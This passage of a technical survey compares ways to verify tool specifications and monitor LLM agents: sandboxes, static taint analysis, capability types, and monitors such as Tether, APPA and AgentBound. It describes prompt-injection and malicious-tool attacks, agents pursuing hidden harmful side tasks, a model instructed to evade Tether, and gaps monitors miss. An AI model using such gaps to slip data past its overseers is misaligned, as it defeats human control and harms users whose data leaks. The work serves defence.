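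AgentDojo's counting can also hide failures. Costa and colleagues found successes they thought it should not have counted. Yin found 11 attacks it had missed, such as transfers to the attacker's account, and an independent reviewer confirmed all 11.

### Damaging a specification on purpose

A more informative test would start with a specification that passes and introduce one error. The tester could delete one declared effect, or change one field from untrusted to trusted, then rerun the attacks and count the harm. If S is the original specification and Sᵢ is a copy with entry i damaged, the cost of that error is

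hᵢ = harm(Sᵢ) − harm(S).

Repeating this for every entry would show which mistakes another rule catches and which defeat the whole defence. Reviewers could then focus on the entries where a mistake would defeat it.

For example, a tester could relabel the subject lines in FIDES's bank as trusted. The planner would then read the attacker's text directly. If it followed the attacker's instructions and requested a payment, the monitor would treat the request as trusted and allow it. In the bank, 48 injections succeeded against the basic planner without policy checks, which gives a rough idea of how many could succeed with GPT-4o after the relabeling.

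If no attack uses the damaged entry, hᵢ will be zero no matter how dangerous the error is, so the tester has to write a new attack for each entry. The tester also needs runs without an attacker, because a tool with an undeclared recipient can leak data during an ordinary request. Finally, the tester must count harm from an independent record of what the tools did, since the monitor's own log would contain the same error.

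One wrong entry would not be an extreme assumption. Shi and colleagues' audit of tool descriptions suggested that perhaps 3% to 7% of tools do something that would invalidate a specification copied from the description. For an agent with 27 such tools, the chance that at least one specification is wrong would be

1 − 0.97²⁷ ≈ 56%

at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, if the errors were independent. The audit found that they cluster on certain servers, so the true chance is probably lower for an agent whose tools come from only a few.

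Yin carried out something close to this test in reverse, by repairing a faulty gate and measuring the effect. The experiment used AgentDojo's travel tasks, with 560 runs for each of three versions of the gate:

| Version | Change to the gate |
|---|---|
| Completed lists | Covers more tools and adds the missing argument names |
| Safe default | Also blocks any high-risk call in which the gate finds no target to check |
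| Match with the request | Allows a target only if it appears in the user's own request |

With the completed lists, one attack through the calendar and email tools still succeeded. The other two versions stopped all attacks of this kind. The safe default worked because Yin did not have to think of every argument name in advance.

The repaired checks also blocked many legitimate actions. During the travel tasks, the gate with completed lists blocked 29 calls, of which 28 were legitimate emails to the user's wife and one was an attack. It was even more predictable that requiring a match with the user's request would block legitimate calls, because Yin had found beforehand that the legitimate targets appeared in the request for only 3 of the 20 tasks.

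## Checking a tool specification against the tool's code

Damaging a specification on purpose can show which entries matter most, but finding entries that are already wrong requires comparing the specification with the tool. A reviewer can read the tool's description, run the tool and watch it, analyse its code, or have it written in a language whose compiler tracks effects. Each successive method can establish more about the tool but needs more access to it.

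An invented tool, find_file, shows how they differ. Its description is "Finds files in the project folder by name" and its specification is R = {project folder} and W = ∅, with no recipients. The code also uploads every query to the vendor's statistics server. As with the note search that sent its terms to an analytics company, the monitor would allow the upload even if a query such as "Dan redundancy" came from a confidential letter.

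### Labels derived from the description

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that can write tool specifications automatically. The system turns an agent's run into a graph of which data influenced which action, and checks labels along the graph. The conversation doesn't show everything a tool touches, so AgentArmor also keeps a registry with an entry for each tool. The entry for git_clone, which copies a software project from the web, records that the tool creates a local folder from the address it receives.

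AgentArmor can generate these entries before anyone uses the agent:

1. It extracts the name, type and meaning of each parameter from the tool's description.
2. It decides whether each parameter is data or a reference to data, such as a file path. For a reference, it also decides whether the tool reads or writes the data.
3. It works out which parameters the return value depends on.
4. It assesses the tool's risks and assigns labels, using rules about where the tool comes from.

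The rules for return values are as follows:

| Source of the tool | Integrity of its results | Confidentiality of its results |
|---|---|---|
| External, public | Low | Low |
| External, official | Medium | Low |
| Internal, public | Medium | High |
| Internal, trusted | High | High |

The integrity column is a sensible starting point, because a tool from an unknown developer may well return untrusted text. The confidentiality column is riskier. If an operator downloads find_file from a public server and runs it on a company laptop, the tool returns the names of private files, but the rule labels them as low confidentiality. AgentArmor also scans data for sensitive content while the agent runs, which might correct the label.

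These steps would not reveal the upload, because the description of find_file doesn't mention a network. A specification generated this way has the same omissions as the description, and AgentArmor explicitly assumes that tools behave as specified. DCIChecker compares descriptions with code, so it might detect the upload.

Wang, Liu and colleagues set out five research questions, but none covers how often the generated labels are correct. They report that AgentArmor cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 41% to 3%, while the share of completed tasks fell only from 73% to 72%. But AgentDojo's attacks are in the data that tools return, so the results don't show whether the registry misses any of the tools' own effects.

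Description-based labelling is still useful as a first draft. It needs only the tool's description, so it works even for a remote service whose code is secret. Wang, Liu and colleagues are also right that writing every entry by hand is slow and error-prone.

### Running the tool under observation

A tester can instead run the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records the files the tool opens and the connections it makes. The tester then compares this record with the specification. A single call to find_file would expose the upload, because the record would show a connection to the vendor and the specification lists no recipients.

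*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a suitable sandbox for MCP servers, with an interceptor that records the web requests a server sends to outside services. A simpler monitor that recorded only the address and port of each connection would show that find_file contacted the vendor, but not that it sent the query.

Undeclared reads are harder to test for, because the tester has to decide which files the tool should need. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes MCP-FSD, a program that infers where those files are from how the server starts, the file paths in its input schema, its description and its source code. MCP-FSD puts a fake credential outside the inferred area and a harmless marker inside it, and makes an ordinary call to check that the tool can do its job within that area. If the tool then reaches the credential, it has read something it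 shouldn't need.

The inferred area is a guess based partly on the description. Someone checking a specification for a proof could instead use R(f) and put the fake credential anywhere outside R(f).

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests what reaches the language model. Its program, SandScope, plants unique strings in files, environment variables and tool arguments. It then calls the tool and searches the output for those strings. If a string from a file turns up, the tool must have read that file, and the specification is wrong if R(f) doesn't include it.

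In a test on 100 software repositories containing MCP servers, SandScope completed a basic scan of 35. A second pass, which used the tools' input schemas to choose arguments, ran 33 of these again and found planted strings in the output of 12. These results don't necessarily indicate faulty tools, because a tool that repeats its own argument counts, and a file reader is supposed to return the file's contents.

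A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Tan and colleagues state plainly that it does not prove the absence of a flow, and SandScope can miss one for several reasons:

- It skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they write, delete, install or run things. This makes the scan safer, but it leaves out many of the tools whose write sets matter most.
- It sets every yes-or-no argument to yes and picks the first option from every list, so it never runs code that depends on other choices.
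- It compares text, so it can miss a secret that a tool has compressed or encrypted.
- It doesn't log in to accounts or carry out long tasks, and some effects may appear only then.

More runs help if an effect occurs at random. Suppose find_file uploads a fraction p of its queries. The chance that n independent test calls all miss the upload is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the tool uploads one query in a hundred, 100 test calls will miss the uploads 37% of the time, and 300 will miss them about 5% of the time. But if the tool uploads only on Fridays, any number of test calls on a Monday will miss the uploads. A malicious tool could also check whether it is in a sandbox and behave well there.

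Even so, running a tool can reveal effects that examining its code misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a program that scans each server's code and also runs the server in a sandbox. The program gave a deliberately malicious JavaScript server a risk score of 0.0 after the scan and 60.7 after the sandbox run. The scan looks for signs of capabilities such as running commands or writing files, so a score of zero means only that it found none.

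### Inferring a summary from the code

Static analysis examines code without running it. Some kinds go beyond searching for suspicious patterns and cover every path through a program, including paths that run only on certain days. They can sometimes prove that an effect never happens.

Researchers who analyse programs faced the problem of tool specifications long before agents existed. A large program calls thousands of library methods, and analysing each one's full code at every call takes too long, so analysts use a summary of how data moves through each method. If a summary omits a flow, analysts can conclude that a leaking program is safe. A library summary has the same role in program analysis as a tool specification has in a proof about an agent, and soundness means the same thing for both.

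*Symmaries* (Khakpour and Berthier, 2025) automatically infers summaries from Java bytecode, the compiled form of Java programs. Each summary has a guard and an effect. The guard is a condition on the labels that must hold for a call to be secure. The effect describes how the call changes the labels and which objects may share memory afterwards. In FIDES's terms, the guard resembles a policy check before the call, and the effect resembles the relabelling of everything in W(f).

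One of their examples is a Java method that writes bytes to a file. In simplified form, its guard is

level(context) ⊔ level(data) ⊔ level(indices) ⊔ level(file) = public.

The context is whatever led the program to make the call, and the indices select which bytes to write. The analysis treats the write as a public output, so the call is secure only if everything that influences it is public.

To find a guard, Symmaries looks for states in which secret data would reach a public output. It then works backwards to find the conditions under which the method can never reach such a state. When one method calls another, Symmaries uses the called method's summary instead of analysing its code again. Khakpour and Berthier report that this approach scales to programs with hundreds of thousands of lines.

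If find_file were a Java method and the analysis treated network requests as public outputs, the guard would be

level(context) ⊔ level(query) = public.

A search that stayed on the machine would not need this condition. A reviewer who expected no recipients would see from the guard, without reading the code, that the query goes somewhere public.

Khakpour and Berthier prove that their summaries guarantee noninterference, apart from what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. The guarantee covers leaks through which action the program takes, as well as direct copying. For example, if find_file uploaded only the word "yes" whenever a query mentioned redundancy, its guard would still require the query to be public.

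However, the analysis can't examine the native code, outside Java, that the file-writing method ends by calling, so someone has to supply a correct account of what that code does. The summaries also cover only confidentiality, with two levels. The guard for find_file would show that the query must be public, but it wouldn't include the vendor's name, which the reader rule needs. A specification for FIDES would also need integrity labels for the results.

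### Checking a summary that someone else wrote

Computing a precise summary can take too long for large programs. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) of Amazon Web Services instead check a proposed summary. This is closer to what an operator with an existing tool specification needs. Their method works on Go programs.

They describe a method by a set of flows from its inputs to its outputs. If Φ is the proposed set and Ψ is the set of flows that can happen in any call, the proposal is sound if

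Φ ⊇ Ψ.

The checker never has to compute Ψ. It starts with the set Φ⊤ of all conceivable flows and removes the proposed ones:

must-not-flows = Φ⊤ \ Φ.

If the checker can prove that none of these happens, the proposal is sound. Some proofs are easy, because data can't flow back to the caller through an argument that the method receives as a copy or never changes, and it can't flow out of an argument that nothing reads. If these rules aren't enough, the checker analyses the method's own code and works out what would have to be true of the methods that code calls. It then checks those methods in the same way.

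Suppose a Go version of find_file receives a query, a folder and a connection to the vendor's server, and returns a list of names. Its author proposes

Φ = {query → result, folder → result}.

One of the must-not-flows is query → connection. If the upload stores the query in the connection object, the checker can't prove that this flow is absent. It reports the flow, so the reviewer knows where to look.

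The result could be different if find_file opened the connection itself. The proposed set can cover only the method's parameters and return value, which don't include the network, so the checker could approve the set even though the query leaves the machine. To catch the upload, an analyst would have to treat the network library as a forbidden destination and look for calls to it inside find_file. If the connection were a global variable, which any part of the program can use, the checker, as a precaution, would not report the proposal as sound.

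Kishor and colleagues tested the checker on 97 models written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for six Go projects. One model can cover every implementation of a shared interface, so the 97 models covered 2,535 methods:

| Result | Share of methods |
|---|---|
| Proved sound | 93% |
| All must-not-flows ruled out, but the code uses features that the analysis can't fully handle | 2% |
| Not proved | 5% (118 methods) |

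Some of the 118 failures may be false alarms, because the checker can fail to prove something true. All 118 failures came from one project, and Kishor and colleagues attribute them to a model for an interface with many implementations.

The 93% figure overstates how much the checker established. For more than 2,000 of the methods, the language model proposed that every input could flow to every output. Such a model is sound by construction, so checking it proves almost nothing about the code. Fewer than 535 methods had models that ruled anything out, and the checker failed on 118 of these, more than a fifth. However, the broad models caused no extra false alarms in the tests, so they seem to have been precise enough for the questions tested.

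A language model wrote all 97 models, so the experiment doesn't show how often people write unsound ones. Kishor and colleagues note that several established analysis programs accept users' models without verifying them.

Kishor and colleagues' proofs also assume that the existing models of Go's standard library are sound and that parallel parts of a program don't interfere with each other's memory. The checker ignores implicit flows, so it would miss the version of find_file that uploads "yes" when a query mentions redundancy. Ignoring implicit flows may be acceptable for a system like FIDES, which aims only to stop direct copying, but a proof of noninterference has to account for them.

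Each proof applies to one version of a program, so someone has to repeat the check after every change. That seems practical, because checking all the models for a project took between 2 and 141 seconds. An operator with access to the source code could run the check before installing each update.

### Default assumptions that suit libraries but not tools

An analysis has to assume something about any method that has no summary. An established checker for Java assumes that every unannotated library method returns untrusted data, which causes many false alarms. TaintTyper, the checker that Karimipour, Das and colleagues (2025) present in *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)*, assumes that such a method returns untrusted data only if it receives some. They knowingly gave up full soundness for this more convenient default, and they report that TaintTyper missed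 few flows as a result.

This default works well for a library method that shortens a file path, since the result comes entirely from the argument. It would be dangerous for an agent's tools, because many of the most important ones fetch data from elsewhere. If a mail-reading tool received the trusted argument "latest" and returned an attacker's email, TaintTyper's rule would label the email trusted.

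### Types that list what code may do

A compiler can check some of a tool's effects while compiling it. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this with an experimental feature of the programming language Scala 3. In their system, TACIT, an agent writes a short Scala program instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler checks the program before it runs.

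The method depends on capabilities, which are values that give a program access to something, such as a file or the network. A function's type lists the capabilities it may use. For example, a function that writes text to a file f has the type

String →{f} Unit.

The function takes a string, returns nothing useful (Unit) and may use f. The list in braces includes every capability the function uses, and possibly some it never uses. The list is therefore a sound specification in the sense used here, although it covers only access to capabilities. If the list is empty, the function is pure, meaning it can compute a result but has no side effects.

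Suppose the type of find_file declares that the tool uses only the project folder, but its code also uploads data. The upload needs a network capability, so the compiler rejects the code. The developer has to remove the upload or add the network to the type, where a reviewer can see it. The compiler checks every path through the code, so it also rejects an upload that runs only on certain days.

TACIT also uses types to protect secrets. It wraps confidential data in a container, and the agent's code can process the contents only with pure functions. If the query "Dan redundancy" came from a confidential letter, the agent couldn't pass it to a function that uses the network. The same rule, applied strictly, would also block a find_file that only searches locally, because it still needs access to the folder. The library would have to provide a special operation for searching with a secret query.

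Odersky and colleagues still trust the compiler, the library of capabilities, the software that runs the compiled code and, if the agent uses one, a local language model for confidential text. They do not trust the agent's own model, which they assume may be helping an attacker.

Ordinary Scala has features that can hide a capability from the compiler, so TACIT forbids them in the agent's code. Library authors can still use them in modules marked @assumeSafe. This is reasonable for a module that, for example, keeps a private cache of earlier results, because nobody outside can observe the effect. But the compiler doesn't check that the marked module is safe. If find_file were in such a module, it could upload queries with no network capability in its type.

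The compiler also can't check anything outside the Scala program. TACIT lets developers write typed wrappers for existing MCP servers, but the type describes only the wrapper. In one of Odersky and colleagues' examples, an agent uses a separate language model to summarise confidential contracts. The types ensure that this model receives no capabilities, but they can't ensure that the service running it discards the contracts afterwards. Odersky and colleagues leave that to the surrounding infrastructure.

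### Four versions of the same upload

The methods can't be strictly ranked, because a method that can prove more may still miss an effect that a simple test would catch. The table shows what each method would probably do with four versions of find_file, assuming that the static analysis treats network requests as outputs.

| How the query gets out | Labels from the description | Sandbox test | Static analysis | Compiler that tracks capabilities |
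|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool uploads every query | Miss it | Finds it | Finds it | Rejects the code |
| The tool uploads queries only on Fridays | Miss it | Finds it only on a Friday | Finds it | Rejects the code |
| The tool uploads every query through native code | Miss it | Finds it | Misses it if the description of the native code is wrong | Accepts the code if the module is marked as safe |
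| The tool sends queries to a declared search service, which passes them on | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it | Accepts the code |

An operator who has the code should therefore both analyse it and run it. A proof covers paths that a tester might never try, and a sandbox run can catch mistakes in the proof's assumptions about native code. Neither method can detect a search service passing queries on to others, because this happens on somebody else's computer.

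### Remote services and later changes

Suppose the vendor turns find_file into a remote service. The agent now sends each query to the vendor as a declared part of the search. The operator can examine the code that sends the request but not the code that receives it, which the vendor can change at any time.

An outsider can still run a few tests, such as putting a unique web address in a query and watching for visitors. A visit from an unrelated company would be evidence that the vendor had passed the query on. Even if nobody visited, the vendor might have stored the query or sold it to someone who never opened the address.

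With local code, an operator can at least tell when a check is out of date. The operator can record a cryptographic hash of the file that passed the check, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and refuse to run any other version. This would have stopped the malicious update of postmark-mcp from running until someone had looked at it. Users of a remote service can't do this because they have no file to hash.

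### What a signature shows

A vendor could publish a formal specification and sign it with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the specification and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the specification is true. If the vendor of find_file signed a specification that listed no recipients, the signature would be valid even though the tool would still send queries to the statistics server.

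Signatures would help against impersonation, as with postmark-mcp. If Postmark had signed a specification along with the hash of its own package, the copy that Koi found could not have passed as Postmark's once its developer changed the code. But an operator would have had to know to look for Postmark's signature. The developer could also have signed a false specification with a different key, and signed another for the malicious update.

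A signature also makes a vendor easier to hold responsible. If a company signs a promise that its service doesn't share queries with anyone, and a customer later finds that it does, the company can't easily deny having made the promise. This may deter an established business, but probably not an anonymous developer who can start again under another name.

### What a registry adds

A registry can keep specifications out of the reach of the people who write tool descriptions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, assume that an attacker may control the descriptions the model reads. Their gateway therefore checks each proposed call against a separate registry entry, the user's request and the current policy. An attacker who rewrites a description may mislead the model, but doesn't change the facts the gateway uses.

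Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and the gateway gave the intended answer in all of them. It allowed none of the 96 calls that seriously contradicted the recorded facts. These tests show that the gateway applied its rules correctly to the registry entries, but they don't test the entries themselves, which Zhu and Wang assume are correct. If the registry listed no recipients for find_file, the gateway would have no grounds to block a search. Zhu and Wang's guarantees also exclude malicious code inside an authorised tool and side effects that bypass the gateway.

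A registry would be more useful if each entry recorded who checked the tool, how, when and for which hash. An operator could then see whether an entry rests on a proof about the current version or on a language model's guess from a description. For a remote service, the only evidence available would usually be the vendor's promise and perhaps an auditor's report.

Some processors can narrow this gap by producing a signed statement of which program they have loaded, a technique called remote attestation. If the hash in that statement matched code that an auditor had checked, the operator would know that the service was running that code at that moment. But the code might legitimately send queries to another company's database, in which case the operator would need the same evidence about that company.

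## Restricting tools whose effects are unknown or change

A reviewer can compare the specification of find_file with its code because find_file does one job. A shell runs whatever command the agent types, so even a reviewer who has read all its code can't predict what it will read or write. Browsers and database query tools have the same problem. A database tool may return a public price list for one query and a customer's medical record for the next.

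### One command with different effects

Suppose Ann's agent uses a shell to run this command:

`cat notes/*.txt > summary.txt`

It joins all the text files in the notes folder and writes the result to summary.txt. If the folder contains a.txt and b.txt, the call has these sets:

R = {notes/a.txt, notes/b.txt} and W = {summary.txt}.

A colleague then adds c.txt, which is only a link to salaries.csv in another folder. The agent runs the same command again, and now

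R = {notes/a.txt, notes/b.txt, salaries.csv}.

If summary.txt were a link to a file on a public website, W would change too, and the salaries would be online. The sets therefore depend on the tool f, its arguments and the state d of the machine. A fixed read set R(f) is sound only if

R(f) ⊇ R(f, args, d) for all args and d,

and the same goes for W(f). For a shell, R(f) would have to include every file the agent's account can open, and W(f) every file it can change and every network address it can reach. Such a specification would be sound but almost useless.

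Narrower tools can have this problem too. *My Credentials, Please* defines a tool's reach as everything it could touch, given any arguments an attacker can influence. For example, Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks versions of files, had a tool called git_add that marks files for the next saved version of a project. The tool also accepted files outside the project, and another tool that displays pending changes then returned their contents. A specification that listed only the project folder would have been correct for ordinary arguments but would have missed the other files an attacker could reach.

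### Running a command before deciding whether to allow it

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor that works out the effects of each terminal command by running it. Tether handles a command as follows:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer above the real file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes stay in the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
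3. It translates these records into actions of 11 kinds, such as reading, copying and uploading a file.
4. It checks the actions against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether has to allow or block a network request while the command is still running. If a later action breaks the policy, Tether can discard the command's file changes but can't take back a request it has already forwarded.

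System calls show that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not whether the second file contains anything from the first. Tether therefore treats anything a program writes as a combination of all the files it has read. This can label a harmless file secret, but otherwise Tether would miss real copies.

Labels stay with files from one command to the next. In Sistla and colleagues' example, a company's server inventory is sensitive and a status report is public. The agent uploads the report to GitHub, copies the inventory over it, and then repeats the upload command exactly. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy changed the report's label:

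new label(report) = label(inventory) ⊔ label(report's folder) = sensitive.

The same rule works if the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files. By contrast, Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, has rules that search a log of past events, so its authors must write a pattern for each possible chain of copies. With m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k steps takes

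m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns, or 120 for three kinds of action and four steps. A fifth step would evade them all.

Tether also keeps a label for the agent's conversation. The conversation takes on a file's label when a command prints the file, but not when a command copies it without printing it. The agent can therefore move a secret file and still send public messages, much as FIDES lets its planner pass on a hidden variable.

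Like CaMeL, Tether can still miss leaks through what a program does not do, because it checks only one run at a time. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee noninterference or control such implicit flows.

### What Tether's tests measured

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, which cover system administration and software engineering. In some runs the agent pursued only an ordinary task, while in others it also pursued a harmful one. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a language model reviews proposed commands.

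| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Ordinary runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line doesn't show what a script will do. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected system files and 7 from contact with undeclared hosts, so an operator might have wanted to know about many of them. The other 17 came from reading secret files, often through a command that searched the whole machine. Tether can't detect whether the agent used anything from the secret files that such a search opened.

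The perfect score covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues also examined the other runs that they could replay. In 28.2% of these on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena, judging the agent's behaviour required understanding the content, as when an agent puts malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, used databases or background processes. Tether can't follow data through these. A stricter policy can detect and block them, but it also blocks honest work that needs a database.

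Sistla and colleagues had also tuned the policy on benchmark runs. They used a language model to draft it, tested each draft, and revised it until it stopped blocking too much. They set each task's labels without using information about the harmful tasks, which makes the comparison fairer, but a new policy would probably still do worse on unfamiliar work.

Tether replaces separate specifications for thousands of commands with one translation from system calls to actions. This seems to be an improvement, because a mistake in the translation only has to be fixed once for all programs. But the translation can still have omissions, and the machine-checked proofs about Tether's policy start from the translated actions, so they would not reveal them.

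To look for omissions, Sistla and colleagues generated chains of file operations with known correct labels, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also told a language model to get past the monitor in ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed gaps. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. Ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain.

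### Data with an unknown label

Tether can watch a command on the operator's own machine, but a remote tool with no annotations gives it much less to observe. APPA handles such tools by marking their results as unknown. Kravchenko and colleagues do not place "unknown" between trusted and untrusted, because it means only that nobody has yet established the label. APPA therefore tracks the label L established so far and a set U of sources that still need one. With stricter labels higher in the order, two pieces of data combine as

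(L₁, U₁) ⊔ (L₂, U₂) = (L₁ ⊔ L₂, U₁ ∪ U₂).

Suppose Ann's agent uses an unannotated tool to look up a supplier. APPA lets the agent read the record, summarise it and call tools whose rules don't depend on the missing label. If the agent then tries to email the summary, the reader rule depends on who may read the record. APPA runs a cast, a function the operator has registered to settle unknown labels. The cast might look up the record's owner in a company directory or run a classifier. If no suitable cast exists, or the cast fails, APPA blocks the email.

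Each cast has a ceiling, the most lenient label it may assign. Say that the readers established so far are Ann, Bo and Cy, and the cast's ceiling is {Ann, Bo}. Only Ann is really allowed to read the supplier's record, but the cast wrongly returns {Ann, Bo}. The summary's readers become

{Ann, Bo, Cy} ∩ {Ann, Bo} = {Ann, Bo}.

The agent can now leak the record to Bo, but the ceiling prevents it from sending the record to Cy. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no sequence of casts can exceed the ceilings. They also prove that if every cast returns a label at least as strict as the correct one, any check that passes with casts would also pass with complete annotations. Whoever writes the cast must therefore correctly supply the information that the tool's specification would otherwise have stated.

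The unknown label describes what a tool returns, not what it does with its arguments. If the supplier lookup forwards every search term to an advertiser, APPA does not check that transmission. An operator would need another rule to keep secrets out of the arguments of unannotated tools.

No experiment measured how much unknown labels alone reduce task completion, but Kravchenko and colleagues did measure the reduction from APPA as a whole. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that they designed alongside APPA, agents completed 535 of 600 runs with enforcement and 546 with a permissive version. The reduction was much larger on AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark of attacks on agents, where APPA completed 510 of 720 runs (70.8%) and an ordinary agent completed 648 (90.0%). Scoring explains part of this gap. Three tasks usually failed because APPA's restricted answer format left out an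 exact phrase that the scorer required.

APPA's high completion rate on Bench-Corp depended on its ways of recovering from a block. For example, it can ask an outside authority to approve a single call, or let the agent read untrusted data in a separate conversation that returns only a fixed-format answer. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of runs. The share fell to 56.5% without separate conversations and to 35% without recovery plans. An operator with many unannotated tools and few casts will probably see more failures than the main results suggest.

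### Labels for whole tools at a gateway

SAMOS needs less information about individual pieces of data. It runs at a gateway, a program between the agent and its MCP servers. The operator replaces the servers' addresses in the agent's settings with the gateway's address, so every call passes through the gateway. According to Ntousakis, the gateway keeps one confidentiality level for the whole session and updates it after each call, using the levels that people have assigned to the tools.

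In the GitHub attack that Ntousakis studied, a stranger posts an issue on a user's public project. The issue contains instructions for the agent to collect information from the user's other projects and publish it. When the agent lists the issues, the gateway marks the session as public. If the agent then tries to open a private project, the gateway blocks the request, so the agent has nothing private to publish. The same rule would also block a user's legitimate request to compare a public bug report with private code.

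Labels that apply to a whole tool work badly for a shell. A cautious operator would have to label the shell as reading private data, because it can open private files, and as writing to public places, because it can send data anywhere. The gateway would then block the shell from reading private data once the agent had read something public, and an ordinary flow rule would stop it from writing to a public place once the agent had read something private. The shell would be unusable in almost any session, though the operator could replace it with narrower tools.

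### Choosing restrictions from the possible harms

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes building agents for narrow tasks and deciding what to forbid before choosing labels. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk fields that looks for dangerous interactions between parts that each work correctly.

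One example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change events and send emails. A user books a medical appointment that overlaps a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting, and its email to Bob reveals what the appointment is for, even though there is no attacker and every tool works as intended.

The analysis begins with the people affected, here the user and the other attendees. Developers list what each group values and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private details. Attendees value prompt notice, so another is learning too late that a meeting has moved. Developers then work out which actions could cause each loss and write precise rules to prevent it. An email must not include information private to anyone but its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee after changing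 an event.

To enforce these rules, Doshi and colleagues would require MCP servers to supply three labels: what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A label may also be "unsure". Each rule then belongs to one of four levels:

| Level | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private details may not go into an email to someone who shouldn't see them |
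| Mustlist | Requires the action | Every attendee gets an email after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | The first notice to each attendee after a change needs no approval |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

An "unsure" label could lead to a confirmation request, whereas APPA would look for a cast. Asking for confirmation is convenient when doubts are occasional, but Doshi and colleagues themselves warn that frequent requests make people approve things without reading them.

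The levels can also conflict. One cautious option the paper mentions is to block all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and the mustlist requires an email after each change, so it couldn't reschedule anything without breaking a rule. The paper's alternative, hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, would avoid this conflict.

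Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a mathematical model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems and searching for violations of their rules. The search quickly found runs that leaked private data when the model had no policies. After they added policies, it found no leaks in any run up to a fixed length, and some useful runs were still possible. They had not yet built a policy engine for real agents. They also leave open how an operator would verify labels from an unfamiliar vendor, but suggest trusted vendors, certification or, eventually, checks against the code.

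### Confinement by the operating system and network

An operator who can't verify a tool's claims can sometimes enforce them. For example, the specification of find_file lists no recipients. If the operator runs it in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and the network, and turns the network off, its upload to the vendor fails. For effects that the container controls,

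actual effects = attempted effects ∩ permitted effects ⊆ permitted effects.

If the specification lists everything the container permits, it is sound for these effects, whatever the code attempts. The block works even if the tool tries to upload queries only on Fridays or through native code, which some methods of checking can miss.

Confinement also makes missing entries in a specification easier to notice. A missing entry that could otherwise cause a silent leak instead makes some feature stop working, and somebody complains. The risk then shifts to extra entries, since an operator in a hurry may permit every address a tool requests to get it running again.

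*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves specific folders and addresses, and a container blocks the rest. In one of the paper's examples, a malicious server's tool for looking up places appears to contact Google Maps but builds a different address from number codes while it runs. A reviewer could easily miss this in the code, but a firewall that permits only Google's address blocks the connection.

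A language model can draft the manifests from source code. Bühler and colleagues sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. This figure covers broad kinds of access, not exact addresses. The container added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, so speed is a weak argument against confinement.

However, AgentBound installs the server's package before it turns on the network restrictions, so a malicious installation script could in principle send data out first. The server's developer also supplies the manifest, so an update could request more permissions, and the user would have to notice the new request and refuse it.

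*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine, with files read-only by default, network access limited to approved addresses, and no access to the host's passwords or keys. There is some evidence that such limits stop real faults without breaking the tools. *My Credentials, Please* reports 150 cases in which a tool disclosed a file outside its proper scope when it ran without limits, but did its normal job in a sandbox without disclosing the file. The count includes only cases that met all these conditions, so it is not a success rate.

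Operators can restrict a tool's access to local files, network connections and the environment variables that hold passwords. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent misuse within the permitted limits. For example, a tool with write access to a project can delete it. A tool that may contact GitHub can upload data to an attacker's project there, because that project uses the same network address as the legitimate one.

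A firewall around postmark-mcp would probably have failed for the same reason, since the tool presumably sent its hidden copies through the same mail service as the genuine messages. To stop them, the operator would have needed a separate program that reads each outgoing message and removes unapproved recipients.

### What each measure still trusts

| Measure | What the operator no longer has to take on trust | What the operator still has to trust |
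|---|---|---|
| Tether | Descriptions of what terminal commands do | The operating system, the tracing and proxy software, the translation into actions, and the files' starting labels |
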